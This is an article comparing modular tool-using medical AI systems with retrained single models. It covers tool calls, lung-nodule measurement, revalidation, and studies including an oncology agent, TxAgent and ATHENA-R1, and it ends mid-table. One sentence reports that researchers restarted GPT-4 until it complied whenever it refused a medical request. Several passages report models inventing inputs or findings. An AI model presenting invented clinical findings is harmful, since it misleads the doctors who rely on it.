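# Modular, tool-using AI versus retrained single models: maintenance, transfer between sites and the approval of new capabilities

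## Two ways to give an AI system a new capability

Developers can give an AI system a new capability by connecting it to a separate program that already does the job, or by training the system's central model to do the job itself. Both methods are common, and a user may never learn which one was used. They change different parts of the system, so they differ in how much of the earlier testing still applies. This matters a good deal in medicine, where regulators review many products before sale and a changed product may need a new review.

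### Models, systems and configurations

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when a model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the model on an enormous and mixed body of data, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a foundation model, a broad base on which others build products. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and costs far less. It is further training on a narrower dataset, such as the report's example of a large collection of radiology images, to make the model better in one domain. "Retraining" means any training that changes the weights,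 from a fresh start to a light fine-tune. In an ordinary network, developers don't set aside particular weights for particular jobs, so the same weights may help both to summarise a letter and to read a scan.

People rarely use an AI model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) writes such a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the set of other components and *D* the design that joins them. The paper excludes fine-tuning on its own from this category because it refines the model without adding anything around it. To add a capability, developers can connect a program, which adds a member to *C* and usually requires some adjustment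 to *D*, or retrain a model, which replaces a member of *L*.

A tool is a separate program, database or specialist model that an AI system can call to do one job. The orchestrator is the language model that decides which tools to call, what inputs to give them and how to use the results. *From chat to act* (Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho, 2025) instead calls the language model the decision engine and uses "orchestration layer" for the part that holds the memory and the plan. A modular system combines an orchestrator with tools that people can add, replace or remove separately. The alternative is a single general model, often called monolithic, which does every task itself. The same language model can be used in either arrangement, so *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classed a system as an "agent" by its overall design, regardless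 of how capable its model was.

A configuration is the exact set of model version, tool versions, prompts, documents and settings running at a given moment. Two hospitals that bought the same assistant may have different configurations. A single hospital may also have a different configuration in March from the one it tested in January, which is known as version drift.

### One tool call, step by step

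Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant to measure the nodules on Tuesday's chest scan, and the assistant has a measuring tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the exchange that follows such a request. Other systems differ in detail.

1. The software puts a description of each tool into the model's prompt, next to the doctor's request. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a form listing the fields to fill in and what may go in each.
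2. The model produces either an ordinary answer or a structured request that names a tool. It has only the descriptions and the conversation to go on.
3. In the same request the model fills in the inputs, here perhaps a patient number and a scan number. If the patient has had three scans, this is where the wrong one can get in.
4. Ordinary software runs the tool. The model itself never runs anything, and for a tool that the customer has built it never receives the code, only the schema and whatever comes back.
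5. The result enters the conversation as further material for the model to work from. The model then writes its answer or requests another tool, and the loop goes round again until it makes no more requests.

For the description in step 1, Anthropic recommends at least three or four sentences covering when to use the tool, when not to use it and what it does not return. It calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". For a nodule tool, the description would include the kinds of scan the tool can handle. A hospital could therefore change how its assistant behaves by rewriting the description, without changing the model or the tool.

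Models increasingly receive tool definitions through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. A server that follows the standard supplies a list of its tools on request, and the list may change. If a call fails, the server returns an error message that the model can often use to correct its inputs and try again. The standard also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

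An AI system can give a wrong answer even when its tool works perfectly, because the model may pass the tool the wrong input. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a calculator and tested whether it could turn a question in English into the right calculation. The calculator did all the arithmetic, so every error came from the model giving it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. A model trained on numbers written as digits scored 100% on new questions with digits but 15.6% on questions with numbers spelled out as words. Training on words worked well for both. The model was small by current standards, and today's models could do the task easily, but errors can still occur when a model passes input to a tool, and testing the tool alone will not find them.

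*MRKL Systems* described a router, itself a small neural network, that sent each question to one of a set of "expert" modules, some of them neural and others plain programs or databases. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting text. The model learned which tool to call, when, and with what inputs, and it beat a model about 25 times its size on a test of factual recall. The name "compound AI systems" came from a 2024 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) credits Zaharia and colleagues with defining them as systems that handle AI tasks "using multiple interacting components".

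*Toolformer* also shows that the two routes were never wholly separate, because the model learned to call tools through retraining. Tool use still depends partly on training. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common operations and trains its models on them, so Claude calls those tools more reliably than a customer's own equivalents. A newly connected hospital tool would start without that advantage.

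### A hospital that wants lung nodules measured

Suppose a hospital has a cancer-care assistant that reads patient records, looks up treatment guidelines and drafts summaries for the doctors' weekly case meeting. Ferber and colleagues have built and tested a broadly similar oncology agent. The hospital now wants its assistant to measure lung nodules.

A nodule is a round or irregular spot in the lung tissue, between 3 mm and 3 cm across. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* reports that 13% of people have one in routine imaging and 33% in screening. Most are harmless, and size and growth help doctors decide which need attention. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, recommends volume over diameter for measuring solid nodules because it is more accurate and reproducible, but notes that researchers have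 not studied volume tools well for fainter, subsolid nodules.

The hospital could connect an existing tool, such as Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), cleared for sale on 27 May 2026. It fetches chest CT scans from the hospital's image archive, finds nodules of 4 mm and above, and returns an outline of each with its volume, diameters and average density. It is cleared only for people in lung cancer screening, on scans that show both lungs, as an aid to a radiologist who is reading the same scan, and not for telling benign nodules from malignant ones. Fujifilm tested it on 300 scans from three regions of the United States, 100 of them with nodules. Fifteen chest radiologists read every scan with and without the tool, at least four weeks apart. With the tool, their accuracy rose from 0.768 to 0.835, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork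 and 1 is perfect, and they read each scan about 45 seconds faster.

That evidence is respectable, but it covers only radiologists who looked at the tool's marks on screening scans. It does not cover a language model that calls the tool and copies a volume from its output into a summary for doctors who may not open the scan. Many of the hospital's patients also fall outside the screening population because they already have cancer. Madrid-García and colleagues hold that an agent must rely on a clinically validated tool to read images. Even if the hospital follows that advice, it still has to check the rest of the chain and whether the clearance covers its intended use.

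The hospital could instead retrain the central model, probably through its supplier. Radiologists would outline and measure nodules on perhaps several thousand scans, and engineers would fine-tune the model on them until it could measure nodules directly from a scan. Nobody would have to write a tool description, and no handover between model and tool could go wrong. But retraining would also change the weights the assistant uses for everything else, from guideline searches to case summaries.

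| | Connecting the measuring tool | Retraining the central model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The list of tools, the text in the prompt that describes them, and the software that carries scans and results back and forth | The model's weights, and possibly its behaviour on any task |
| What stays the same | The orchestrator's weights, the other tools, and the measuring tool's own code and weights | The existing tools, prompts, documents and interface |
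| What needs testing again | Whether the orchestrator calls the tool at the right times, sends the right scan and reports the numbers correctly; how the tool does on this hospital's scanners and patients; some of the assistant's older tasks | The measurements, from the beginning; all the older tasks the hospital relies on; whether the model still calls its existing tools properly |

The older tasks appear in both columns because the new tool's description is in the prompt with the others and can affect which tool the model picks. The size of each effect has to be measured.

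Radiology research has examples of both techniques. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RadFabric, which coordinates 14 specialist chest X-ray models and two models that handle images and text together, and ReclAIm, which monitors the performance of image classifiers and fine-tunes those that decline. ReclAIm found a decline in 8 of 18 classifiers, by as much as 40.6%, and restored them to within 2% of their original performance. It is a modular system whose parts are retrained, so a hospital can use both techniques.

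### Validation, external validation and revalidation

Validation means testing that a component or system performs well enough for a stated use. Some engineers distinguish it from verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, groups validation with defining a system's purpose and uses "verification" for checking that the system works as specified. In medicine, "validation" often covers both.

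A tool that works "well enough" can still make errors, sometimes large ones. For example, qCT LN Quant measures nodules that a user has already found. Innolitics' *qCT LN Quant*, a summary of the product's FDA file, reports median errors of 11.1% for the long diameter and 20.7% for the volume in a test on 216 solid nodules, with three expert radiologists as the reference. A doctor can allow for these errors when a nodule seems to have grown by 15%, but only if the assistant reports the margin of error along with the volume.

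External validation repeats the test on data from another site, with different scanners, patients and local practices. Published evidence of this is thin. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 lung-nodule products with the CE mark, which is required for sale in the European Union. It found 60 published studies, but none for six of the products. Of these studies, 24 used data from more than one centre, 4 used data from more than one country, and 27 were independent of the vendor. Authorisation also doesn't establish how well a tool will work at a particular hospital. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) found that an FDA-cleared tool in clinical use at Massachusetts General Hospital frequently disagreed with the radiologists' reports. Disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong, but a hospital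 would want to know about it before an assistant began to quote the tool.

Revalidation means repeating some or all of this testing after a change, and the hard part is deciding how much to repeat. If Fujifilm updates the nodule tool, somebody has to judge whether the results of the 300-scan study still apply. If the assistant's supplier switches to a newer language model, the study of the tool remains valid because the tool has not changed, but the tests of the handover are out of date. In its clearance letter, the FDA refers Fujifilm to separate guidance on which changes may need a new submission, and reminds the company that it must review, approve and document design changes whether or not they need one. Regulators can also authorise some changes in advance, under what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan.

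### Three positions

Advocates of modular systems would leave the central model unchanged and add separately validated tools. Karpas and colleagues put the strong form of this view in 2022, writing that independently trained experts let a developer add capabilities cheaply while guaranteeing that existing ones do not suffer, and that only the router needs retraining. Advocates of the single general model would train one model to do all the tasks and test it as a whole. A third approach is to find separable blocks of weights inside the model, each serving one capability, that a developer could add, replace or remove while the others stay fixed.

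The disagreement is partly about whether one part of a system can change without disturbing the rest, and whether performance measured at one hospital carries over to the next. It is also about maintenance, since suppliers keep changing models and tools after the hospital has tested them. Finally, it concerns what the law requires before a changed system goes back into use, and who in the hospital must approve a capability added without any model training.

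## The case for adding validated tools

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) argue for and test the modular approach to medical AI in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*. The team, based mostly at German university hospitals, gave GPT-4 a set of cancer tools and tried the combination on simulated patients. They make several independent claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

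### What the advocates claim

Treatment guidelines change often, and a model that relies on what it learned in training goes out of date until someone retrains it. Ferber and colleagues would keep the knowledge outside the model, in a database of guidelines, so that updating it means replacing a document. Searches of Google and PubMed, an index of medical research, would cover what the guidelines do not yet include. *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers questions about drugs. The FDA approved the cancer drug Bizengri in December 2024, a year after the training data of the agent's language model ended, but the agent looked up the current label and correctly named the two cancers the drug treats. This works only if the model looks things up, because replacing a document does not change what the model learned in training.

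The second claim matters most to regulators. Ferber and colleagues argue that developers can validate each tool, update it and bring it into compliance separately. A hospital could then build its assistant partly from devices that regulators have already authorised, and a new version of a mutation detector would require retesting only that detector. Ferber and colleagues add that US and European rules currently restrict the approval of an all-purpose medical model, since regulators expect a device to serve a single purpose. But authorisation of the individual tools may not extend to the system built from them, since a clearance such as the one for Fujifilm's nodule tool covers only a stated use.

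A more practical argument is that no single organisation has access to the scans, tissue slides and genetic results it would need to train one model for all of medicine. A cancer centre with thousands of slides can train a slide-reading model on them, and hospitals with no such collection can use the finished model. In 2025, Ferber and colleagues also doubted that a general model would match narrow ones at specialised jobs, such as predicting rare mutations or measuring a tumour to the millimetre, but they left the question open. General models have improved a great deal since, though the argument about data doesn't depend on whether they can match narrow ones.

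Finally, a doctor can inspect what each tool returned, such as the outline that one program drew round a tumour, the probability that another gave for a mutation, and the guideline passage behind the recommendation. In *TxAgent*, a blog post about the drug agent, Gao and Zitnik (2025) likewise promise "transparent reasoning traces". A single large model gives the doctor only a conclusion and whatever explanation it writes. The specialist models are still neural networks and don't explain why they give a mutation a probability of 80%, but the doctor can find out which part of the system produced a wrong number.

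### An oncology agent built around GPT-4

The agent could use GPT-4 Vision to write radiology reports from scans and MedSAM to outline tumours and measure their area. Three small models used microscope slides to predict KRAS mutations, BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that affects the choice of treatment. The agent could also search the web and PubMed, use a calculator, and query OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them. Ferber and colleagues added a library of about 6,800 documents from six sources, mainly clinical guidelines.

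Each case ran in two stages. In the first, GPT-4 read the patient's history and a request with three or four parts, drew up a plan, and called the tools it chose, sometimes feeding one tool's output into the next. For one patient, it had MedSAM outline the same tumour on two scans from different dates, then used the calculator to find that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. In the second stage, which the researchers required for every case, the system searched the documents. It broke the question into up to 12 smaller ones, found the 40 closest passages for each, kept the best ten, and wrote an answer with a citation for every sentence or two.

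The 20 patients were fictional, and most had cancers of the digestive system. Before seeing any answers, the researchers wrote down what a good one should contain, in specific terms such as a named drug combination rather than just "chemotherapy". Four doctors with expertise in oncology then graded the answers by majority vote, with ties going to the worse grade.

| What the doctors counted | Result |
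|---|---|
| Necessary tool calls that the agent completed | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Expected statements covered by the agent | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
| Expected statements covered by GPT-4 with no tools or documents | 30.3% |
| Parts of the requests that the agent answered | 63 of 67 (94.0%) |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Wrong statements | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
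| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |
| Citations to an irrelevant passage | 59 of 257 (23.0%) |
| Citations to a passage that contradicted the statement | 4 of 257 (1.6%) |

The jump from 30.3% to 87.2% is the study's best-known result, but part of it reflects access to the patient's data. GPT-4 on its own could not open the scans or the slides, so it was answering questions about tumours it could not see. A single model that reads images would also have had access to them. The study also added the tools and the documents together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

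GPT-4 omitted eight required tool calls, but every required call it made worked. The researchers also rewrote each patient with 15 combinations of age, sex and origin, and found that performance varied mainly with the number of tools a case needed. Almost a quarter of the citations led to a passage that was irrelevant to the statement, which weakens the claim that doctors can easily check the system's statements. The system made six potentially harmful statements across 20 patients, or roughly one for every three patients.

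In two cases, the slide tool's result conflicted with the patient's notes about a mutation. Encouragingly, the agent pointed out the conflict, recommended a genetic test to settle it, and set out the treatment options for either result.

### Keeping the tools and replacing the orchestrator

If the parts of a modular system are as separable as its advocates hope, developers should be able to change the language model and keep everything else. Ferber and colleagues tried this with two open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. Meta's Llama-3 70B completed 25 of the 64 necessary tool calls (39.1%), and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B completed five (7.8%).

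The two models failed in different ways. Llama missed some tools, but more often it chose the right one and left out inputs or gave wrong ones, which crashed the program. It also made 62 unnecessary calls, some of them using tumour locations it had made up. Mixtral did not make 42.2% of the necessary calls and failed at another 50.0%. Changing the model while keeping the same tools was enough to turn a system that mostly worked into one that mostly failed.

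The comparison slightly favored GPT-4, because the researchers had written the instructions for it and only shortened them for the other two models. All three models are also long superseded, and current open-weight models would do far better, so these scores are not a sound basis for choosing a model today. But a tool's test results are still useful to a new system only if the orchestrator can operate the tool.

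Hospitals have practical reasons to make this swap. Ferber and colleagues considered GPT-4 unsuitable for real patients because using it would send their data to a company's servers, and they hoped to move to a model that runs locally. Suppliers also withdraw models. According to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company shut off gpt-4-0125-preview, the version used in the study, on 26 March 2026, less than ten months after the paper appeared. A hospital that had adopted the agent as published would have had to replace its orchestrator.

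### What the oncology study did not test

Ferber and colleagues compared GPT-4 with tools against GPT-4 without them. They did not test a model fine-tuned on the same kinds of scans, slides and guidelines, so a hospital can't use the study to choose between adding tools and retraining. *MedRAX* (2025) comes closer to that comparison, for chest X-rays. It compares an agent with tools to two models with specialist training in medical images, LLaVA-Med and CheXagent, and two general models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. The agent came first in all seven categories of a 2,500-question test that its developers had written, and first overall on a set of outside questions. But on the 380 outside questions about fine distinctions between findings, CheXagent scored 59.0 and the agent 52.6.

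The oncology experiment is a leading argument for validated tools, but its own tools also had little validation. Ferber and colleagues trained and tested their slide models on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, so good results there are weak evidence of how the models would perform on another hospital's slides. They had no expert outlines to check MedSAM against, and some of the public scans may have been in GPT-4 Vision's training data. The researchers acknowledge these limits and say the tools still needed independent validation. They argue that a working hospital would substitute better-tested tools, such as MSIntuit, a clinical-grade detector of microsatellite instability. That may well be right, but it assumes that a hospital can exchange one tool and keep the rest of the results, which is the point in dispute.

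No experiment tested the claim about regulatory compliance. The study reports no submission to a regulator, and no trial in which the team updated one tool and checked that the rest of the system performed as before. The researchers also ran each case only once, and when GPT-4 refused a medical request, they restarted it until it complied. They reasonably call the work a proof of concept.

### TxAgent and ATHENA-R1

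A group at Harvard Medical School has tested tool use on a much larger scale, though with simpler tools. TxAgent, the drug agent that looked up Bizengri, has 211 tools, most of which fetch facts from FDA drug labels and from databases of diseases and drug targets. Its central model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, is small. A separate search model first selects the tools that look relevant, because it is difficult for a model to choose correctly among hundreds of tool descriptions in one prompt.

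Gao and colleagues tested TxAgent on 3,168 questions about drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, which were unlikely to be in the language models' training data. It answered 92.1% correctly, compared with 66.3% for the much larger GPT-4o. On 456 questions about choosing a treatment for a particular patient, it scored 75.0%, 13.6 points higher than GPT-4o.

Two further experiments isolate the contribution of the tools, which the oncology study could not do. In a multiple-choice version of the drug test, TxAgent scored 78.4% with a tenth of its tools and 93.8% with all of them. When GPT-4o replaced the tools and answered each call from memory, the score fell to 72.7%. However, the researchers had written the questions from FDA labels, which TxAgent could look up with its tools but GPT-4o had to recall. The results are therefore good evidence that looking information up works better than recalling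 it, but weaker evidence about clinical judgement.

Gao and colleagues also show that connecting a model to the tools was not enough. They gave the same toolbox to two other models, ToolACE and WattTool, which were built from the same Llama model and fine-tuned for general tool use. Both failed to give any valid answer to more than half of the open-ended drug questions. TxAgent succeeded after fine-tuning on 378,027 examples drawn from worked solutions that used these tools. The leading example of a modular system in medicine therefore depended on retraining its orchestrator.

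Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*, measured how much that training matters. Their ATHENA-R1, the successor to TxAgent, has 212 tools and is built on another small model, Qwen3-8B. Before any of this training, the model scored 39.2% on the 456 treatment questions. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised the score to 66.5%. Practice with the live tools, with rewards for correct answers, gathering evidence and making valid calls, then raised it to 74.8%. In these three tests, the model itself matched its free-text answer to one of the options. When GPT-5 did the matching, as it did for all the competing models, ATHENA-R1 scored 82.9%.

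The researchers also offered the toolbox to GPT-5, a far larger general model with no training on these tools.

| Model | Share of cases in which it used tools | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | None | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 with tools available | 1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 with tools required | All | 70.2% |
| ATHENA-R1 | All | 82.9% |

When GPT-5 could choose whether to use the tools (second row), it called them in about five of the 456 cases and scored more than five percentage points lower than it did without tools, a loss of some 24 correct answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the learned skill of working with tool results and that access alone does not supply it. But tool results in about five cases cannot account for the whole loss. Either the presence of the tools changed GPT-5's answers, or much of the drop was chance. A hospital that connects a tool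 would want to know which, because if presence alone changes answers, a new tool can affect cases in which the model never uses it.

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and the finding doesn't hold for every general model and every tool. *CureAgent* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) reports results from a competition on treatment questions that used the same toolbox. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer general model, scored 71.0% alone and 81.3% with ordinary web search, while TxAgent, the specially trained agent, scored 69.3%. These results count against the view that medical work needs a medical agent, but they still support giving a model outside sources.

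Xie and Zhang also got better results by combining models without retraining them. They had TxAgent collect the evidence and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper general model that scored 63.1% alone, draw the conclusion. The pair scored 74.7%, better than either model alone. A larger arrangement, with three groups of ten TxAgents each feeding a Gemini model that could search the web, reached 83.8%. Leaving the conclusion to Gemini made sense because, in most of the failures the researchers examined, TxAgent had found the evidence it needed but not used it. When they moved TxAgent from a library of just over 200 tools to one of more than 600, however, its accuracy on a validation set fell from 92.0% to 87.5%. Adding tools had improved accuracy when TxAgent had trained on all of them, but many in the larger library were new to it.

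ATHENA-R1 also provides the best evidence that people value being able to inspect an AI's steps. In 110 blind comparisons, 23 evaluators with knowledge of rare diseases saw its answer and reasoning alongside those of another model, usually the untrained Qwen3-8B. They preferred ATHENA-R1 for traceability in 95.5% of comparisons but for accuracy in only 58.2%, which suggests that showing the steps impressed readers more than it improved the answers. The study did not measure whether seeing the steps helped anyone catch mistakes. Doctors also disagreed when three of them rated the agent's advice on a heart-attack patient with severe asthma, giving average scores of 4.75, 4.38 and 2.17 out of five.

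### Training the tool instead of the agent

Some training seems unavoidable, so a developer has to decide which part of the system to train. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to improve AI agents, compares training the central model with training a tool for it to use. Its main example is a pair of systems that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Search-R1 trains one model to search and answer, and needed about 170,000 examples. The other system, s3, needed 2,400 examples to train a separate search model, with the answering model left unchanged.

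Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, explain how this works. The search model writes a query, reads the results, keeps the useful documents and decides whether to search again. It then passes its selection to the answering model, whose weights never change. The training reward is the improvement over a plain search:

gain(*Q*) = Acc(*G*(*Q*, *D*<sub>s3</sub>), *A*) − Acc(*G*(*Q*, *D*<sub>plain</sub>), *A*)

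Here *Q* is the question, *A* the correct answer, *G* the answering model, and *D* the set of documents it receives, either from s3 or from a plain search. Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers trained only on questions that the answering model got wrong after a plain search, so the second term was always 0. The search model therefore received a reward exactly when its documents turned a wrong answer into a right one. It was trained only for this task, and training took 114 minutes on five graphics processors, compared with 3,780 minutes for Search-R1.

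The smaller effort did not reduce average accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, answering from the documents each system had found, averaged 58.9% with s3 and 57.8% with Search-R1 across six sets of general questions. On five medical sets it averaged 76.6% and 71.8%, although neither system had trained on medical questions. Search-R1 still did better on the general set with the lowest scores, where an answer requires facts from several documents.

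Jiang and colleagues warn in the survey that this is "not a controlled experiment", because the two systems differ in their design and component models as well as in what the developers trained. The figure of 2,400 also somewhat understates the data s3 needed. The researchers first ran an existing model over almost 170,000 questions to find those that a plain search could not answer, then drew the training examples from the 70,000 or so they kept. That screening takes much less computation than training, but a developer would still need a large pool of questions with known answers, which may be the hardest thing to get in medicine. The "tool" in s3 is also itself a language model with 7 billion parameters, so s3 still involves retraining, though outside the central model.

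Changing the central model worked much better in the s3 experiments than in the oncology study. The researchers trained the search model with one version of Qwen2.5 as the answering model, then paired it with a smaller version and with Claude 3 Haiku. It beat plain search with all three, without further training. This is probably because the central model in s3 only had to read the documents it received, whereas Llama and Mixtral had to choose among the oncology tools and fill in the inputs. A hospital that expects to change its language model every year or two could therefore use a separate component to operate its tools, and keep that component when the model changes.

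## The case for retraining one general model

TxAgent and ATHENA-R1 did well only after their developers had trained the central model to use the tools. Advocates of a single general model would argue that if the central model needs training anyway, developers can train it to do the medical job itself, and then no tool call can go wrong. A hospital can rely on the newest general model from a large AI company, which retrains it for everyone's purposes at once, or a supplier can fine-tune a general model on medical data. These two approaches compete with each other as well as with tool use, and some of the best evidence for relying on the newest general model also counts against fine-tuning.

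### Why one model might do better

Training a model on several tasks can make it better at each of them. A model that has learned to recognise fluid around the lungs can use that knowledge when it writes a report on an X-ray, whereas a separate detector and a separate report writer would each have to learn it from their own data. When Google left chest X-ray classification out of the training for Med-PaLM M, a medical model it built in 2023, the model wrote worse X-ray reports.

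The benefit depends on how the training goes. In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) trained one model to locate organs and tumours, estimate tumour sizes, and measure angles and distances. In the last stage, they compared training on the three tasks together with training on them one after another, and the results were about the same. They note that a model trained on tasks in sequence may forget the earlier ones, and that joint training suffers when some tasks have far more data than others.

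A tool also discards information. The nodule tool in the hospital example returns an outline and a few measurements, and leaves out everything else on the scan. Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality:

*I*(*D*; *t*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*D*; *X*)

Here *X* is the scan, *t*(*X*) is what the tool returns, *D* is the diagnosis, and *I* is how much information one quantity gives about another. A model that receives only the tool's output can't recover information the tool left out. This matters when a detail's importance depends on something elsewhere in the record, such as an old tuberculosis infection that would explain a scar near the nodule. A single model can process the scan and the history together. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model for radiology, which drafts reports from the images, earlier studies and clinical context.

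The inequality shows only that the information is available to the model, which may not use it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing general and medical models with text-only controls. Models also have difficulty with long records. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long and fragmented medical files, the best general model passed 43.9% of the tasks. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, therefore want any system that combines several kinds of data to prove that it beats the best single test. A modular system can also avoid much of the loss if its orchestrator can read images and receives the scan along with the tool's measurements.

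Each tool in a modular system has its own description, input form, supplier and version number, and somebody has to maintain them all. The oncology agent of Ferber and colleagues crashed when Llama left out inputs that its tools required, which can't happen to a model that has no tools. Ten tools that each exist in an old and a new version can form 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, configurations, and a hospital will have tested very few of them. But a single model still needs connections to the image archive and the patient record, and when it makes a mistake, a doctor has fewer intermediate results to check.

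The broadest argument comes from outside medicine. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit increasingly cheap computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and programs that relied on large-scale search or learning overtook them. By analogy, splitting a cancer case among a tumour outliner, a mutation detector and a guideline search builds in a human idea of how to divide the work. A large enough model might find a better division, or not need one.

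The analogy is inexact. Many tools in a modern medical system are trained neural networks, so the hand-built part is mainly the division of labour between them. Extra computation also improves a general model that chooses when to call a tool. Learning needs data as well as computation, and privacy rules and the rarity of many diseases limit the supply of medical data. Above all, the essay gives no dates, and a hospital has to choose a system now. Predictions about timing have a poor record in radiology. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Sutton agreed with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in 2016 that deep learning would soon take over radiologists' work, but nearly ten years later radiologists are still overburdened.

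Finally, a better base model can improve many tasks at once, whereas a company that sells separate tools has to improve them one by one. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general models on 50 difficult cases in September. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that a new general model from Google, released soon afterwards, scored 51% on the same cases. A hospital already using Google's general model could have had that improvement without labelling any scans.

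### From Med-PaLM M to general models without medical training

By 2023 the FDA had authorised more than 500 medical AI models, most of them for one or two narrow tasks. That year, in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, Moor, Banerjee and colleagues proposed a single model that would accept any mix of images, records, test results and text, and would take on a new task when a user described it in plain words. They also warned that such a model would be unusually hard to validate, because nobody could list in advance everything that people might use it for.

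Med-PaLM M appeared a few months later. It performed 14 tasks with one set of weights, including answering medical questions, classifying skin lesions and writing X-ray reports. Its developers reported results competitive with or better than those of the best specialist models on all 14. When clinicians compared reports on 246 chest X-rays, they preferred the model's report to a radiologist's in up to 40.5% of cases. Baydili and colleagues write that developers of foundation models now adapt one pretrained model instead of building a new one for each clinical question. Baydili and colleagues add that the ability to perform many tasks does not automatically make a model competent in every clinical setting.

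Other researchers soon questioned whether the medical training was necessary. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, which changed a general model's prompts but not its weights. For each question, it picked suitable worked examples, had the model write out its reasoning, and combined several answers generated with the options shuffled. On standard medical tests, it matched or beat models with specialist medical training. That result supports using a single general model but weakens the case for retraining one on medical data.

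### General and medical models on difficult scans

RadLE 2.0, the 2026 version of the radiology test, has 200 cases and also measures whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Each model rates its confidence, gains points for confident correct answers, loses them for confident wrong ones, and scores zero for declining to answer. According to The Decoder, radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Models with specialist medical training did much worse than the leading general models. Many of the specialist models attempted almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

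*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a review of tests for invented findings. General models avoided inventing anything in a median of 76.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for medical models, although the two groups did not differ significantly in overall performance. The review suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow body of clinical material strongly biases a model towards certain findings. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models also did no better than several general ones. According to that study, this does not show that medical fine-tuning is useless, because the models also differed in size, generation and overall capability. The same caution applies to most of these comparisons, since medical models are often small and the leading general models are very large.

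Specialist training can still give better results when the general model has had little training on the type of image. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares Google's small medical model, with 4 billion parameters, to the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash at finding abnormalities on three-dimensional chest CT scans. On a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms, the medical model scored 26.9 out of 100 and the general one 8.5. Neither score is close to usable, and stronger general models have appeared since. In *Super-Generalist* (2026), general models for abdominal CT covered many diseases but consistently scored below methods that added specialist knowledge.

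### Measuring a lesion

Advocates of tools reply that specialist programs are still better at narrow measurement tasks, which is what the hospital needs in the nodule example. Yao and colleagues tested this on tumours and other lesions from public collections of scans. They gave 17 downloadable models an image and its scale and asked for the lesion's length and width. The best model, Gemma 4, had an average error of 72.6%, and all the others had errors above 100%. The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 121,000 examples of their three tasks and compared it with BiomedParse, a specialist model that outlines whatever structure the user names.

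| Model | Average error in lesion size | Lesions measured to within 10% | Cases with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, no further training | 72.6% | 16.8% | 98.9% |
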